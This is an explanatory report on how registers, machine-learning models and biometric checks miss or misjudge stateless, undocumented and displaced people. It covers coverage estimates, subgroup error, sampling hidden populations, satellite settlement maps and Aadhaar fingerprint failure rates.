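# How AI systems perform on people missing from official records and training data

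## Who is missing from records and training data

Governments and aid agencies use software to establish who a person is, how old they are, what language they speak and whether they qualify for help. Some of this software looks people up in a register, and some uses a machine-learning model, a program that learns patterns from example data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Stateless people, people without papers and people who have fled their homes are often missing from the register, the example data or both. A system that works well for settled citizens can therefore turn these people away or misjudge them, and its operator may never find out.

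### The groups and how they overlap

A 1954 UN convention defines a stateless person as someone whom no state considers its national under its law. Whether a person meets this definition depends on how officials apply the law to them in practice, not only on what statutes say. The World Bank's *Building Statelessness-Sensitive ID Systems* (2026), a guide for people who design identity registers, therefore treats statelessness as a question of both law and fact.

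"Undocumented" can mean lacking proof of identity or lacking proof of lawful residence. A migrant who has overstayed a visa but has a valid passport is undocumented only in the second sense. A child whose birth was never registered has no proof of identity but may well be a citizen. The World Bank thinks most people without official identification are regarded as citizens by their governments. But officials may begin to doubt the citizenship of people without papers who, for example, belong to a minority, live near a border or have a real or supposed tie to another country.

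Displaced people are people forced from home by conflict, persecution or disaster. Under the 1951 Refugee Convention, a refugee is outside their country of nationality, or of habitual residence if they have no nationality, and cannot or will not return because of a well-founded fear of persecution for their race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. An asylum seeker has left their country and asked for protection but has not yet received a decision. An internally displaced person has fled home without crossing an international border.

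One person can belong to several of these groups. The clearest case is the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority from Myanmar, many of whom are both stateless and displaced. They made up 1.8 million of the world's 4.5 million reported stateless people at the end of 2025, according to *Global Trends* (2026), the yearly statistical report of the UN refugee agency (UNHCR). About 1.2 million of them were refugees in Bangladesh, and another 225,200 were internally displaced in Myanmar.

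The Rohingya are not typical of stateless people. According to the World Bank, most have never crossed a border and are long-term residents of a country, often the one where they were born, that has left them without citizenship through gaps in its nationality law or in how officials apply it. UNHCR's totals are consistent with this, although they record displacement rather than migration. At the end of 2025, about 1.6 million stateless people were displaced and 2.9 million were not. The largest groups that were not displaced were in Côte d'Ivoire (931,000) and Thailand (about 610,000).

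### How many people, and what the figures cover

UNHCR's *Figures at a glance* gives the newest displacement totals, which are preliminary figures for the end of June 2026. The newest estimate of the number of people without identification comes from World Bank data for 2024, which Eichholtzer (2026) summarised in *Making Digital Credentials Work for Everyone*.

| Group | Latest figure | What it covers | Source |
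|---|---|---|---|
| All displaced people | 118.2 million | The three groups below, less an overlap in Gaza | UNHCR |
| Refugees | 41.7 million | Includes 6 million Palestine refugees under a separate UN agency, UNRWA, and 7.2 million others in need of international protection | UNHCR |
| Asylum seekers | 8.6 million | People still waiting for a decision | UNHCR |
| Internally displaced people | 69.4 million | Only those who fled conflict or violence | UNHCR |
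| Stateless people | About 4.7 million | Those whom governments and studies report, including people of undetermined nationality | UNHCR |
| People without official ID | About 800 million | Adults and children without proof of identity, whatever their nationality | Eichholtzer |

None of these figures is a full count. The internal displacement figure leaves out people who fled floods, storms and earthquakes, of whom 13.6 million were still displaced at the end of 2025. The statelessness figure is even less reliable. UNHCR had data from 100 countries for its end-2025 estimate, and some countries with known stateless populations report nothing. The agency says the true number is probably much higher. Most censuses do not ask about statelessness, and those that do use categories based on national law, which are hard to compare. Some people are afraid to tell an official that they are stateless,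 and the World Bank says many stateless people consider themselves nationals of the country they live in.

The 800 million figure combines two measurements. For adults, the World Bank's *Identification for Development (ID4D) Global Dataset* relies mainly on survey answers about owning an ID, and for children it relies on birth registration rates compiled by UNICEF. Children with unregistered births make up more than half of the total, according to Women's World Banking's *Why women lack ID* (2026). The estimate was a billion in 2017 and 850 million in 2021, but the Bank has changed its data collection since 2017, which may account for some of the fall. The figure covers only proof of identity, so it does not measure how many people lack lawful status.

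Registers also grow and shrink for reasons that have little to do with where people are. The recorded stateless population of Bangladesh rose in 2025 mostly because biometric enrolment improved, and some of the newly enrolled people had arrived years before. In Lebanon, UNRWA had 486,300 registered Palestine refugees at the end of 2024, but after a digital identity check and a change of method it put the number living in the country at 228,300. Coverage is the share of the people a system should serve who are in its records or data. Dividing registered names by residents would give a coverage of 213% for Lebanon. Other methods would still be needed to find out whether some residents were missing from the register.

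### Two absences, four situations

An official record is an entry in a register that a state or aid agency uses to recognise a person. Software searches the register for a name, number or fingerprint. If it finds no match, the person at the counter usually learns at once that there is a problem.

Absence from training data gives no such signal. Training adjusts a model until its outputs fit the examples, and the model then computes an output for almost any input of the right form. An age-estimation model still returns an age, possibly to a decimal place, for a photograph of a face unlike any in its training data.

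The following four people are invented, but the circumstances around them are real.

A Ukrainian nurse with temporary protection in Germany is in the register, and the translation software she uses was presumably trained on a great deal of Ukrainian. She can still be affected by ordinary system faults, such as duplicate registrations, since Ukrainians are sometimes registered in more than one country.

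A person can be in official records while their language is missing from training data. For example, the government and UNHCR have biometrically registered a Rohingya widow in a refugee camp in Bangladesh, and her record can be found in seconds. But the aid agency's complaints line uses speech recognition trained on Bengali and English. It transcribes her complaint as fluent Bengali that she did not speak, an error that a better register would not fix.

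A forty-year-old man born in Santo Domingo to Haitian parents has the opposite problem. Dominican law gives citizenship to people born on the territory, but officials often refused papers to children like him, and a 2013 court ruling retroactively took citizenship from tens of thousands of people. He has no papers to prove his identity and may well be stateless. Because he has spoken Dominican Spanish and used a Dominican phone all his life, a model trained on data from his neighbours may work as well for him as for them. But a search for him in official records returns nothing, and retraining the model cannot supply the missing record.

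The last example is a girl of fifteen, born abroad to a Syrian mother after her father disappeared. Syria is one of about 24 countries where mothers cannot pass on nationality on equal terms with men, and nobody registered her birth. She reaches a new country alone, and an official runs her photograph through an age-estimation model trained mostly on photographs of adults. If the model gets her age wrong because its training data included few people her age, she has no birth certificate to expose the error.

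Whether someone is missing depends on the system as well as the person. The Rohingya widow is in a refugee register, but a country's national ID system may not be open to her. According to the 2021 edition of the World Bank's *ID4D Global Dataset*, non-nationals could register in at least 94 countries, a little over half. About 375 million people then lived in countries that kept identity records mainly on paper, where a valid card may have no computer-searchable record.

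Other people have records that are wrong. Jason Tucker (2025), in *Statelessness Studies in an Age of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of online forms whose nationality menu has no "stateless" option, because the designers assumed that everyone has a citizenship or copied an existing list. Stateless people have to leave the box empty or pick a country that is not theirs. Other organisations then buy and reuse the design, and any model trained on the resulting data learns from false entries.

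### What a model learned from

The training distribution is the range of cases in the data a model learned from and how often each occurs. Frequency matters because training typically reduces the average error. If the data includes ten Rohingya speakers among ten thousand Bengali speakers, a model can do very well on average while doing badly on those ten.

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model was trained on and those it is used on. Displacement produces it quickly. Nearly 1.1 million people were newly displaced inside Lebanon in the first half of 2026, and 732,600 returned after a ceasefire in April, according to UNHCR's *Mid-Year Trends*. A model trained in 2025 to tell poor districts from rich ones by their phone traffic would then have been used on a country where much of the population had moved, including some people who had moved twice.

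A single case is out-of-distribution when it differs from the training data in ways that may make the model's output unreliable. Whether a difference has this effect depends partly on the model's task. An unfamiliar surname makes no difference to a model that estimates age from faces, but it might make a large difference to a model that matches names across two databases.

Mean absolute error is the average size of a model's mistakes, ignoring their direction. If *e* is the estimated age minus the true age for each of *n* people, then

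MAE = (|e₁| + |e₂| + … + |eₙ|) / n

If a model's age estimates for four people are off by +3, −3, +1 and −1 years, the errors average out to zero, but the mean absolute error is 2 years. The mean absolute error can still hide large errors in a small group. If a model is off by 2 years for 980 people in a test and by 9 years for the other 20, all recently arrived refugees, its mean absolute error is 2.14 years. If the test left out the refugees, the figure would be 2.0 years, and few people would suspect a nine-year error from so small a difference.

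### Why the error often goes unmeasured

Every term in that formula needs a true age. The girl without a birth certificate has no known true age to subtract, so nobody can say whether the model was off by six months or six years. Other tasks have the same problem. To check a model that flags likely cases of statelessness, someone must first establish who is stateless, which takes a legal inquiry into how one or more states treat the person. Enigbokan (2025), in *Examining the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence in Statelessness Determination*, would use AI for supporting tasks in these procedures and leave the decision on status to people.

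Sometimes the truth emerges later, when a relative finds a certificate or a court settles a nationality claim. Those cases are useful, but they come from people who had a certificate to find or a lawyer to argue for them, so the model's error on them may differ from its error on everyone else.

Missing records are only part of the explanation, because developers often fail to check how their systems perform on different groups even when they could. *Machine Learning and Public Health* (2025), a systematic review of studies that applied machine learning to health, found that about two thirds described their sampling and missing data in moderate or extensive detail. Many had also collected social and demographic data. Yet 86% never mentioned attributes such as ethnicity, disability or migration background, and none tested whether the model's errors affected some groups more than others. The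 systems studied were not for refugees, so the review cannot provide an error rate for refugees. But it suggests that a detailed methods section is poor evidence that researchers checked for differences in error between groups.

An error that nobody has measured may be small. The man from Santo Domingo may get excellent results from a model whose developers never tested it on anyone like him. The operator cannot tell his case from the girl's by looking at the outputs.

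### Tucker's "citizenship-bias"

Tucker, a researcher at the Institute for Futures Studies in Sweden, argues that the gap in the data can remain after a community stops being stateless. A stateless community is shut out of public services for years, so the state's data on who uses those services either show its members being refused or leave them out. Companies sell, merge and reuse other data about them to train models. When the community gains citizenship, nobody corrects or deletes the data already in circulation. Tucker writes that an AI system that assesses who should receive a service "will likely continue to exclude them" unless someone trains it not to.

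Tucker calls the missing data "the citizenship-bias". The idea follows Caroline Criado-Pérez's work on male bias in medicine, where researchers long treated the male body as the standard and collected too little data about women. A later, shorter piece, *We Need to Start Talking About Artificial Intelligence and Statelessness* (Tucker, 2025), describes the bias as a systemic lack of good data about stateless people's lives and needs.

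The argument combines two problems that need different fixes. If the data are full of old refusals, a developer has to remove or correct them, but someone has to collect more data if nobody from the community is in the data.

The exclusion of stateless people is established. The World Bank describes stateless people who cannot open a bank account, take a formal job or buy a SIM card. There is also good evidence that automated systems can carry existing bias into new decisions. Tucker cites the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax agency demanded repayment from tens of thousands of people whom a system had marked as fraud risks. Low-income families and ethnic minorities suffered most, but the scandal is not evidence about people who used to be stateless. Tucker's source for the claim that vast datasets on stateless people already exist is an earlier commentary of his own. The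 most important step in his argument is that old data leads to continued exclusion after people gain citizenship. He supports it with a hypothetical community and an analogy with women's health, but no measured case.

So the conclusion is an inference, and it is more plausible for some systems than for others. A model trained on past decisions about who received a benefit could easily reproduce them, but a program that only reads the nationality field in a current register would stop excluding a person as soon as someone updated their entry.

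UNHCR counts 659,100 stateless people who have acquired a nationality or had one confirmed since 2014. Kenya, for example, has granted citizenship to members of the Makonde, Shona and Pemba minorities. A researcher could compare how often an eligibility model turns down people from these communities and equally qualified neighbours who were always citizens. But the researcher would need to know who used to be stateless, and many of those people have good reason not to want that on file.

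## Measuring coverage and error before a system is used

An operator who wants to catch these errors has to look for them before launch. The operator first decides who the system should serve, then estimates how many of those people are missing from every list, and then tests the system on a sample that includes some of the unlisted people. A team that starts with the sample will probably draw it from the register it already has, so its results will describe only registered people and it won't know how many others there are.

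### Deciding who should be served

The definition should describe people by what they need and where they live, without mentioning papers or registration, as in "everyone in the district who needs medical care." Defining the group as "every registered refugee in the district" would automatically make coverage 100%, because it excludes anyone who isn't registered. For the same reason, a cash programme that picks recipients from phone records, as Togo's did, should count people without phones among those it ought to reach.

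Suppose 1,000 people in a district need care, 400 of them are in the register, and the software correctly identifies 95% of registered people. Then

share served correctly = coverage × accuracy for people covered = 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.38

An audit of registered patients would give a figure of 95% for software that works for 38% of the people who need it.

The definition also needs a date. UNHCR's *ERPIS Wave 2 Weighting Methodology* (2025) describes a two-round survey of the same Syrian refugee households. By the second round, 27.3% of the households had returned to Syria and interviewers could not reach another 8.3%. UNHCR made no correction for the returnees, because they had left the population the survey was meant to describe. The unreachable households were presumably still in that population, so UNHCR adjusted the weights of the other households to compensate for them. When people on its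 list do not turn up, a team testing software on refugees also has to distinguish those who have left the population from those it cannot reach.

### Why censuses and household surveys miss displaced people

Most countries count their population in a census about every ten years, and many displaced people have moved since the last one. Household surveys have the same problem because statisticians usually select census areas at random, list the households in each, and interview some of them. A camp that opened after the census is not among those areas, so it cannot be selected. *Mapping refugee populations at high resolution by unlocking humanitarian administrative data* (Darin, Dicko and colleagues, 2024) points out that, for Cameroon, a standard population map labelled 2020 still relied on projections from the 2005 census.

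Some governments leave refugees out on purpose. A survey that samples from a complete list of areas can also miss displaced people entirely, because they are few and live close together. If 1 in 200 census areas is a refugee settlement, a survey of 300 randomly chosen areas will include no settlements about 22% of the time. Even when interviewers reach displaced households, the questionnaire may have no question that identifies them as displaced. *Development after Displacement* (Van den Hoek, Friedrich and colleagues, 2021) reports that only 26 of 47 refugee-hosting countries identified refugees in their national reports on the UN's development goals in mid-2020.

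Official surveys increasingly include displaced people. In 2026 the UN Statistical Commission adopted a revised handbook on household surveys that, for the first time, has a chapter on them. Kveder and Schmieding, statisticians who work on displacement data for UNHCR and the World Bank, name several surveys that already include displaced people. Among them are Bangladesh's 2025 survey of living conditions, which covers Rohingya refugees for the first time, and Honduras's regular household survey, which has been strengthened to describe people displaced within the country. The Joint Data Center on Forced Displacement's *JDC Annual Report* counts 25 national statistical systems that explicitly include displaced people, up from 18 in 2024. Such surveys also supply training data for AI models. *Transfer Learning for Socioeconomic Estimation in Forced-Displacement Settings* (Ndung'u, Daoud and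 colleagues, 2026) uses survey data to train a model that estimates living standards from satellite images.

So it is worth checking whether the country is one of the 25. Even if it is, a survey of people in a camp provides little information about refugees who rent rooms in a city or stateless people who never moved.

### Settlement maps

Where the census is old, planners often use maps that software makes from satellite images. A model marks the buildings, and planners then spread a known population total over them or pick places to send interviewers. If the model misses a settlement, planners assign it no inhabitants and send no interviewers there.

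Van Den Hoek and Friedrich (2021), in *Satellite-Based Human Settlement Datasets Inadequately Detect Refugee Settlements*, tested four of these maps at 30 refugee settlements in Uganda, home to about 94% of the country's refugees. They compared the maps with 317,416 building outlines from the volunteer-made OpenStreetMap and a Microsoft model. Two of the maps used mostly pre-2016 images, so the researchers separated settlements founded before 2016 from newer ones. In the older settlements, the maps detected a median of 26% of the built area, and a median of 59% of the area they marked as settled had no buildings. In the newer settlements, the figures were 17% and 73%. The maps' developers had reported accuracies of 85% to 99%.

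The four maps failed in different ways. The World Settlement Footprint, produced by the German Aerospace Center, was blank at 8 of the 30 settlements. GRID3 covered 97% of the built area in the older settlements, but about three quarters of what it marked there was open ground, partly because it is designed to outline whole settlements, including the land between houses. GRID3 would have been a much better choice than the World Settlement Footprint for deciding where to send interviewers, though some trips would have been wasted.

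The maps probably did poorly in large part because the buildings are small. The median dwelling in these settlements covers 25 square metres, while one pixel of a 10-metre satellite image covers 100, so a home fills a quarter of a pixel and the rest is soil or plants. The coarser maps did pick up larger buildings, which tended to be administrative offices. Roofs of plastic sheeting or thatch also look different from roofs in the towns that developers usually use to train and test their models. Old images explain some of the misses, but the maps also did poorly at Kyangwali, which was founded in 1960. The building outlines were also incomplete, so some apparent false alarms may have been real homes.

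Those maps are several years old, and the newer evidence on refugee settlements is more limited. Darin and colleagues compared five maps by eye at UNHCR's sites in Cameroon. At the site they show as an example, all five left out a recent extension in the north. They chose the most detailed map and added the missing structures by hand, which required only one dot to mark each structure.

*A Comparative Assessment of Global Building and Settlement Datasets* (Balogun, Gevaert and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent comparison, tested seven products in 135 places. It used the F1 score, which combines the share of real buildings found with the share of marked buildings that are real, and is 1 for a perfect map. A newer version of the World Settlement Footprint scored 0.904 on a grid of 100-metre squares, the best of the four products tested that way, but 0.568 on 10-metre squares. It also showed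 nearly three times as much built area as there was. That map may be good enough to establish that people live somewhere, but it is a poor basis for estimating how many.

It is hard to tell from this how the products would perform in Uganda's refugee settlements today, because Balogun and colleagues give no separate result for such settlements and left out buildings under 20 square metres, which is not much smaller than a typical Ugandan refugee home. The grid-based products generally performed worst in areas with fewer than 20 buildings per square kilometre. Lahrichi, Allabadi and colleagues (2026) found in *Global Building Area Estimation Products* that every product they tested was less accurate in Africa and Asia.

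Some models have also mapped camps successfully. Glazer, Hacheme and colleagues (2025), in *TEMPO*, describe a map that showed the rapid growth of Camp Métché in Chad, which opened in late 2023 for people fleeing Sudan, though this is one camp they chose as an illustration. Gupta and colleagues, in *Mapping Refugee Camps with AI*, trained a model on aerial photographs of the Kakuma and Kalobeyei camps in Kenya, and the buildings it marked there overlapped closely with the real ones. Density causes a different problem in the Rohingya camps in Bangladesh, where conventional models often merge neighbouring shelters, according to *Semi-supervised Shelter Mapping for WASH Accessibility Assessment in Rohingya Refugee Camps* (2025). A survey that treated each marked shape as a household would count two families as one.

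In *AI-Driven Disaster Response and Displacement Monitoring*, Al-Emadi, Imran and colleagues (2025) counted vehicles in satellite images of Syrian cities as a sign of people leaving or returning. These counts miss people who leave on foot, and the detectors also miss many vehicles. In Middle Eastern test images, a standard detector found 20% of the vehicles and a regionally trained one found 68%.

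### Estimating how many people are on no list

Two incomplete lists can give an estimate of the people who are on neither. Suppose a clinic has treated 400 people from a settlement, a legal-aid office has advised 300, and 120 names are on both lists. Of the 300 legal-aid clients, 120 (40%) are also clinic patients. If legal-aid clients are no more and no less likely than anyone else to visit the clinic, then the clinic has seen about 40% of the whole settlement. Its 400 patients are therefore 40% of about 1,000 people. In general,

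N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 400 × 300 / 120 = 1,000

where *n₁* and *n₂* are the lengths of the lists and *m* is the number of people on both. Together the lists contain 400 + 300 − 120 = 580 different people, which leaves about 420 on neither.

The weak point is the assumption that being on one list is unrelated to being on the other. Someone who fears deportation may avoid both the clinic and the legal-aid office. The next table splits the same lists into two groups of people, one of which is wary of having their names recorded.

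| | Settled residents | Wary newcomers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 400 | 800 | 1,200 |
| On the clinic's list | 240 | 160 | 400 |
| On the legal-aid list | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| On both lists | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| Two-list estimate | 400 | 800 | 1,000 |

The true population here is 1,200. If the lists were unrelated, about 100 names would be on both, but settled residents are more likely to use both services, which raises the overlap to 120. Because the formula divides by the overlap, the population estimate falls to 1,000. The calculation therefore gives an estimate of only 420 people on neither list, when there are actually 620.

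The usual margin of error does not reflect this problem, because it accounts for chance but not for the faulty assumption. For these lists, the 95% range is roughly 880 to 1,110, which does not contain the true number.

Estimating each group separately gives the right answer in the table because, within each group, being on one list is unrelated to being on the other. In practice, both organisations would need to have recorded something that separates the groups, such as date of arrival. This method also helps only with people who had some chance of getting onto each list. If another 500 people in the settlement avoid all services, the true number rises by 500, but the other counts in the table and the estimate stay the same.

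The estimate can also be too high. If staff spell names differently and miss 20 of the 120 matches, the estimate rises from 1,000 to 1,200. If two aid agencies divide a settlement between them so that nobody receives help twice, the overlap almost disappears and the estimate becomes far too large. People who leave between the dates of the two lists also reduce the overlap. For people who have reason to hide, analysts can sensibly treat the result as a minimum, but only after ruling out these problems. A third list helps because it lets them check whether some pairs of lists overlap more than others.

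In *Point and Interval Estimation of the Population Size Using the Truncated Poisson Regression Model*, Van der Heijden, Bustami and colleagues (2003) studied immigrants without lawful residence using a single list on which the same person could appear repeatedly. The list came from 1995 police records in four Dutch cities and covered immigrants whom the police had apprehended but could not effectively expel, and who could therefore turn up again. It contained 1,880 people, of whom 1,645 appeared once, 183 twice and 52 more often.

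The reasoning resembles the two-list method. If hardly anyone on the list has been caught twice, being caught must be fairly unlikely, so there must be many people who were never caught. When the researchers assumed that everyone had the same chance of being caught, they estimated about 7,080 people. When they let that chance vary with characteristics such as sex, age and nationality, the estimate from the same data rose to about 12,700. Even the higher figure depends on the police recording the characteristics that affect a person's chance of being caught.

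A system's operator can use the estimate to calculate coverage. If the clinic in the example used its patient list as a register, the list's coverage would appear to be 400 / 1,000 = 40%, when it is really 400 / 1,200 = 33%.

### Sampling people whom no list contains

An estimate of 420 missing people gives only their number. To test the system on them, the operator has to find some, using a method that allows each person's chance of selection to be calculated afterwards.

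A refugee register is often the best starting point, and it can help survey teams find people missing from it. Darin and colleagues used UNHCR's register in Cameroon, which listed 471,386 refugees, 337,223 of whom lived outside the agency's sites. Staff had typed in locations as free text, ranging from "Cameroon" to "behind the tree". The researchers could match 83% of the refugees to a place on a map, but in one province, Mora, they could not match half. They then estimated the number of refugees in every 100-metre square of the country. Survey teams can pick squares at random and visit homes there, where they may also find unregistered refugees. WorldPop, a population-mapping group that worked on the project, has since automated the step of turning such a map into a list of places to sample.

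This only reaches unregistered people who live near registered ones. The map is also less certain than ordinary population maps. Its model explained 62% of the variation between provinces in refugees per resident, while models of total population can explain up to 99% of the variation in what they predict. Registers can also lack other details that a test might need. *Gridding Forced Displacement using Semi-Supervised Learning* (Wells, Henningsen and Kengne, 2025) reports that only a third of UNHCR's registration records had valid place-of-origin data at the most local level. A developer could not rely on those records to find test speakers from each dialect area of a country.

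Screening questions can also find displaced people who aren't on any list of displaced people. A phone survey in Sudan, described in the Joint Data Center on Forced Displacement's *Refugees and IDPs in Sudan*, draws about 1,500 refugee households from aid records in seven camps. It finds internally displaced households by asking ordinary respondents a few standard questions about whether and why they moved, although this only reaches people who have a phone.

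When people avoid officials, researchers can ask them to recruit each other. In respondent-driven sampling, researchers start with a handful of people from different parts of the community. They interview each person and hand out a small number of coupons, often three, to pass to others in the same situation. Anyone who comes in with a coupon gets an interview, a payment and coupons of their own. The limit on coupons prevents one person with many friends from recruiting most of the sample, and after several rounds the sample depends less on whom the researchers started with.

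People with many contacts are still more likely to receive a coupon. The researchers therefore ask how many others in the group each person knows, and weight the answers by one divided by that number. Suppose 50 participants know 20 others each, and a speech-recognition system fails for 5 of them. Another 50 know only 5 others each, and it fails for 15. The plain failure rate is 20 in 100, or 20%. The weighted rate is

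(5 × 1/20 + 15 × 1/5) / (50 × 1/20 + 50 × 1/5) = 3.25 / 12.5 = 26%

The less connected participants count four times as much, since each of them stands for more people whom the coupons did not reach.

This method depends on people knowing each other and reporting their contacts honestly. It might work well for the man from Santo Domingo, whose neighbours include others without papers, but it would probably never reach the fifteen-year-old girl who has just arrived alone. Coupons also create a record of who knows whom, which could endanger people if it were misused, so researchers have good reason to use coupon numbers instead of names. Darin and colleagues present their map of refugees as an alternative to this sampling, but there may be no data to build such a map for stateless or undocumented people who are in no register.

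### Errors that an average hides

Suppose a system is right for 97% of users who make up 98% of the total, and for 60% of the remaining 2%. Its overall accuracy is

0.98 × 0.97 + 0.02 × 0.60 = 0.9626, or about 96.3%

Suppose a system makes one decision for each of 10,000 users, with 294 errors among the 9,800 people in the majority and 80 among the 200 in the minority. Its overall accuracy is 96.3%, less than one percentage point below the majority's 97%, but its accuracy for the minority is 60%. The minority makes up 2% of users and has 21% of the errors.

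The system could fail for every person in the minority and still be right 95.06% of the time overall, which would satisfy a contract requiring 95% accuracy.

Results should be reported separately for each group, and this has to be planned before the test. If a minority makes up 2% of users, a random sample of 1,000 would contain only about 20 of them. It is usually better to recruit more than that, report their result separately, and weight them back down to 2% when calculating the overall figure. The groups should be chosen according to how the system might fail. Nationality could be a poor choice for a speech model if people of one nationality speak several languages, and "refugees" may be too broad for nearly any model.

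### How much a small audit proves

Hidden populations are expensive to sample, so audits of them are often small. Suppose a team tests a system on 60 undocumented people and finds no errors. If the true error rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)⁶⁰, which is about 4.6% when *p* is 5%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the team can therefore rule out only error rates above about 5%.

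A handy approximation is that no errors in *n* cases leaves room for a rate of up to 3/*n*.

| Cases tested without an error | Error rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 20 | about 14% |
| 60 | about 5% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |

For 20 cases, the approximation gives 15%, which is slightly too high. The range is much wider when there are a few errors. Three errors in 60 cases is a rate of 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 14%.

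Small audits can find serious failures. If a system is wrong for 40% of a group, the chance that it is right for all of ten randomly chosen members is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. It is therefore worth testing ten people before paying for a study of 300, and a bad result is reason enough to stop.

These figures all assume that the cases are independent, and cases from hidden populations often are not. Relatives may share a dialect or a way of spelling their surname, and people who recruit each other with coupons tend to be alike. If this similarity halves the information in the sample, 60 people provide about as much information as 30 independent cases, and a system that makes no errors on them could still have an error rate of nearly 10%.

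## Enrolling and verifying people by fingerprint, face or iris

Scanner records from Aadhaar, India's national biometric identity system, only include people who got as far as a scanner. Studies that rely on these records can therefore leave out the people who have the most trouble with the system, even though their samples are usually large enough. One study covers 3.77 million ration cards, which entitle households to subsidised food.

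### How verification works

At enrolment, a device captures an image of a person's fingerprint, face or iris, and software reduces the image to a template, a compact set of measurements. A fingerprint template usually records the position and direction of minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or splits. An iris template encodes the texture of the coloured ring around the pupil. A face template is typically a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a photograph. The system stores the template under the person's ID number.

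When the person comes back and gives that number, verification takes four steps:

1. A scanner or camera captures a new image.
2. Software turns the image into a new template.
3. The software compares the new template with the stored one and computes a similarity score.
4. The system accepts the person if the score reaches a set threshold and rejects them if it does not.

In one-to-one verification, the software compares one person with one record. Searching a whole database for an unknown person is a different task with its own error rates.

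Failure to enrol means that a system cannot create a usable record of a person, for example because the scanner cannot read any of their fingers. A false non-match occurs when the system fails to recognise an enrolled person. A false match occurs when the system treats two different people as the same person. In one-to-one verification, this lets in someone who has given another person's number.

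Two scans of the same finger never produce identical templates, because people press with different force or at a different angle each time. The threshold has to allow for some difference, and the more it allows, the easier it is for an impostor to get through. The next table uses invented scores out of 100. Impostors' scores follow a bell curve around 20 with a standard deviation of 8. Genuine users' scores centre on 70 for office workers and 58 for manual workers, whose fingerprints are more worn, with a standard deviation of 12 for both groups.

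| Threshold | False matches per 10,000 impostor attempts | False non-matches per 10,000 attempts by office workers | False non-matches per 10,000 attempts by manual workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 62 | 62 | 668 |
| 45 | 9 | 186 | 1,393 |
| 50 | 1 | 478 | 2,525 |

Raising the threshold from 40 to 50 nearly eliminates false matches, but false non-matches rise from 0.6% to 4.8% for office workers and from 6.7% to 25% for manual workers. A developer who had tested the system only on office workers might well consider 50 reasonable.

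The best threshold also depends on how many impostors there are. Suppose 10,000 manual workers and 100 impostors each make one attempt. At a threshold of 40, the system rejects 668 of the workers and accepts, on average, fewer than one of the impostors. Raising the threshold to 50 increases the number of rejected workers by 1,857, to 2,525, and prevents less than one fraud on average. That could be worth it at a bank vault, but it is hard to justify at a food distribution.

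### Why some people fail more often

Manual work wears fingerprint ridges down, and cuts and scars interrupt them. Skin gets drier and less elastic with age, so the ridges leave a fainter image. Eczema and some cancer drugs can also blur or remove the ridges. Eye disease can interfere with an iris scan, and children's faces change as they grow, which makes them harder to match. If the image taken at enrolment is poor, the system compares every later scan with a poor template.

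The Indian government acknowledges several of these causes. In *Failure of Biometric Authentication*, a reply to parliament from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, the minister blamed worn fingerprints, badly placed fingers and network errors.

Some of these problems are easy to fix. A clerk can clean the scanner, or check at enrolment which finger gives the clearest image and tell the person to use that one. A second biometric helps most when it fails for different reasons than the first. If fingerprints fail for 20% of a group and iris scans for 5%, and the failures are independent, both will fail for only 1%. The share is probably higher for people in their eighties, who may have both worn fingers and cataracts.

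*Authenticating Welfare Efficiency* (Mudliar, 2026) describes how ration shops in rural Rajasthan check fingerprints. Once the scanner is online, the shopkeeper enters the family's ration card number and selects the name of the person collecting the food. That person puts a finger on the scanner, and a match releases the grain for the whole household. After three failures, the person can wait several hours, sometimes until the next day, and try again, or use a one-time code sent to the phone number in their Aadhaar record. But some families have only one phone, which the main earner takes to work. Without a matching fingerprint or a code, the household gets no grain that month.

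Many farming families send a child to the shop because children's fingerprints are less worn, but people who live alone have nobody to send. Mudliar obtained official authentication data and found that children from households below the poverty line appeared in it disproportionately often. When a child's scan works, the scanner log records a success for the household, even though the child may have missed school and the parents' fingerprints may still be unreadable.

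### Failed attempts and people who go without

A failure rate can count attempts, people or households, and these rates may differ widely. Suppose 100 people visit a shop and each can try up to three times. For 90 of them, each attempt has a 2% chance of failing. The other 10 have worn fingers, and each of their attempts has a 60% chance of failing. On average, the 100 people make about 111 attempts, of which 13.6 fail.

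| What the operator counts | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Attempts | 12.2% |
| People who fail all three attempts | 2.2% |
| People with worn fingers who fail all three attempts | 21.6% |

All three figures describe the same shop on the same day. The first overstates how badly the system works for most people, and the second understates how badly it works for people with worn fingers. If everyone had the same chance of failing on each attempt, nearly everyone would succeed within three tries. Retries help much less for people whose fingers are unreadable every time.

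Even the 2.2% may not all have gone without food. Some might get a code by phone, come back the next day or persuade the shopkeeper to help. An exclusion error is the denial of a benefit to someone who qualifies for it, so counting these errors requires finding out what people received in the end.

### India's published failure rates

Aadhaar gives each enrolled resident a 12-digit number and links it to their fingerprints, iris scans and photograph. It had about 1.34 billion living holders in March 2026, according to the government's Press Information Bureau (2026), and had carried out more than 170 billion identity checks using biometrics, one-time codes or personal details.

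*Aadhaar Authentication Failure in the Public Distribution System of Andhra Pradesh* (Singh and Chhatre, 2019) examines fingerprint checks in the state's ration shops from 1 to 16 December 2017. Of the 3.77 million ration cards that someone tried to use, 94,030 (2.5%) failed authentication. The failure rate was just over 5% in two districts, YSR Kadapa and Vizianagaram. About 92% of the failures were biometric mismatches, and the rest had causes such as an invalid Aadhaar number or missing biometric data in the central database.

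The figure of 94,030 is a count of ration cards, each of which usually covers a whole family, so the number of people affected was probably larger. It does not show how many of these families went without food, since some may have collected it later or by another route. A "biometric mismatch" could mean a worn finger, a dirty scanner or a badly placed thumb, and Singh and Chhatre point out that the error codes did not distinguish between them. A shopkeeper therefore could not tell from the code when wiping the scanner would help.

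Reported national failure rates range from 6.5% to more than 18%, and it is worth checking where each comes from.

| Rate | Where it comes from | How far to rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | The head of the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), which runs Aadhaar, gave it to the Supreme Court in 2018 | An official figure for government services, but an old one |
| More than 18% | A member of parliament used it in a question to the government | It is the questioner's figure, not the ministry's |
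| 6.5% | A recent press article | The article does not name the document behind it, and its counts conflict |

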